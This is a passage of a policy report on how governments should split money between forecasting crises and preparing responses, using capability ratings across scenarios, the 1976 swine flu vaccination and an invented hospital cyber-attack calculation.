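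By this method, all but one of the capabilities rated so far needed advance preparation. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most sets of priorities. A government could therefore start by naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, which costs little, before it settles how likely each crisis is. But when the researchers counted only actions that could decisively alter the outcome, containing a deployed model came first, qualifying in 32 per cent of scenarios, and mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 per cent.

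In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 capabilities were essential to the response. If one were missing, the whole response could fail, as in the chain from signal to working defence. A modest budget that repaired only two or three of them might therefore achieve very little.

These results are only illustrative. The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of outside experts. The method identifies what a government would need, but it does not determine what any particular government already has, when to invest, or what should trigger a response.

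The choice of scenarios can also distort the results. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues weighted all their scenarios equally to avoid relying on predictions, but planners still make a rough forecast when they choose which scenarios to include. If half the scenarios in a library involve cyber attacks, cyber defence gets half the weight.

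### What a ready institution still needs from forecasters

Some defences take years to build, and GCHQ's planned national cyber defence may be one of them. Officials who order such a defence need a forecast of what attackers will be able to do when it is finished, even if the forecast is uncertain.

Other defences work only against a particular threat, so planners need to know how that threat will behave as well as how likely it is. British planners lacked that kind of forecast before COVID-19, but makers of DNA screening software received one about redesigned toxins.

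Triggers also depend on forecasters to choose the indicator and check how well it predicts harm. Without a good indicator, a government may respond quickly to the wrong thing. In 1976, after a soldier at a New Jersey army base died of swine flu, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but no epidemic came. Officials suspended the programme in December after reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

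The government had received a warning, believed it, found the money and acted within months. It could instead have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus began to spread, which would have kept the response fast while leaving time for a better forecast.

AI could also soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive. Institutions could then buy all the forecasts they can use and spend the savings on acting on them. But officials would also have many more forecasts to sort through, which could worsen the problem of unasked questions that the practitioner complained about.

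### Comparing the two investments

The table sets out the conditions that favour each kind of spending.

| | Spend more on forecasting | Spend more on response |
|---|---|---|
| Record of acting on warnings | The institution usually acts in time | The institution often acts late or not at all |
| Type of defence | Slow to build and specific to one threat | Quick to use, or useful against many threats |
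| Effect of new information | It could change which defence is best | The best defence is the same on any plausible forecast |
| Indicators | Nobody knows what to measure | Good indicators exist, but nothing happens when they change |

The hospital example shows how the first condition affects the choice. Suppose criminals may soon use a new AI tool to shut down hospital networks across a country, and the health ministry has an extra $6 million a year to spend. All figures here are invented.

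Such an attack has a 20 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion. Emergency measures, such as disconnecting vulnerable systems and bringing forward repairs, cost $40 million each time and avert half the loss. Forecasters warn of 50 per cent of attacks and give a false alarm in 10 per cent of years without an attack. The ministry acts in time on 30 per cent of warnings. The extra money could add 20 percentage points to either the share of attacks that forecasters warn of or the share of warnings that the ministry acts on in time.

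The next table uses the formula from the earlier hospital example to give the average yearly gain, before subtracting the $6 million.

| Starting point | Gain from better forecasts | Gain from better response |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry acts on 30% of warnings | $5.5 million | $8.6 million |
| Ministry acts on 50% of warnings | $9.2 million | $8.6 million |
| Ministry acts on 80% of warnings | $14.7 million | $8.6 million |
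| Ministry acts on 30% of warnings, but the chance of attack is 5% | $1.4 million | $1.5 million |

At the starting response rate of 30 per cent, only better response is worth its cost. Better forecasting would match it if the same money raised the share of attacks with a warning by 31 percentage points. But once the ministry has raised its response rate to 50 per cent, spending another $6 million on forecasting brings a gain of $9.2 million. The ministry should therefore pay for both if it can, starting with response.

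If the chance of attack is only 5 per cent a year, neither investment is worth $6 million. On these figures, better response pays for itself only when the chance is above about 15 per cent. The ministry therefore needs at least a rough forecast before it spends money on response, but it does not need to know whether the chance is 25 or 35 per cent.

The calculation leaves out that a trained response team could also help with ordinary computer failures, and that other countries could use the same forecasts at almost no extra cost. It applies only if the emergency measures are ready to use, so it does not cover slower defences such as replacing old medical equipment.

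The least certain input is how much $6 million would improve hospitals' response. The ministry could learn more by sending unannounced practice warnings before and after paying for extra staff, and counting how many hospitals carry out the agreed steps in time. If nearly every hospital passed the first drill, the money should go to the forecasters instead.
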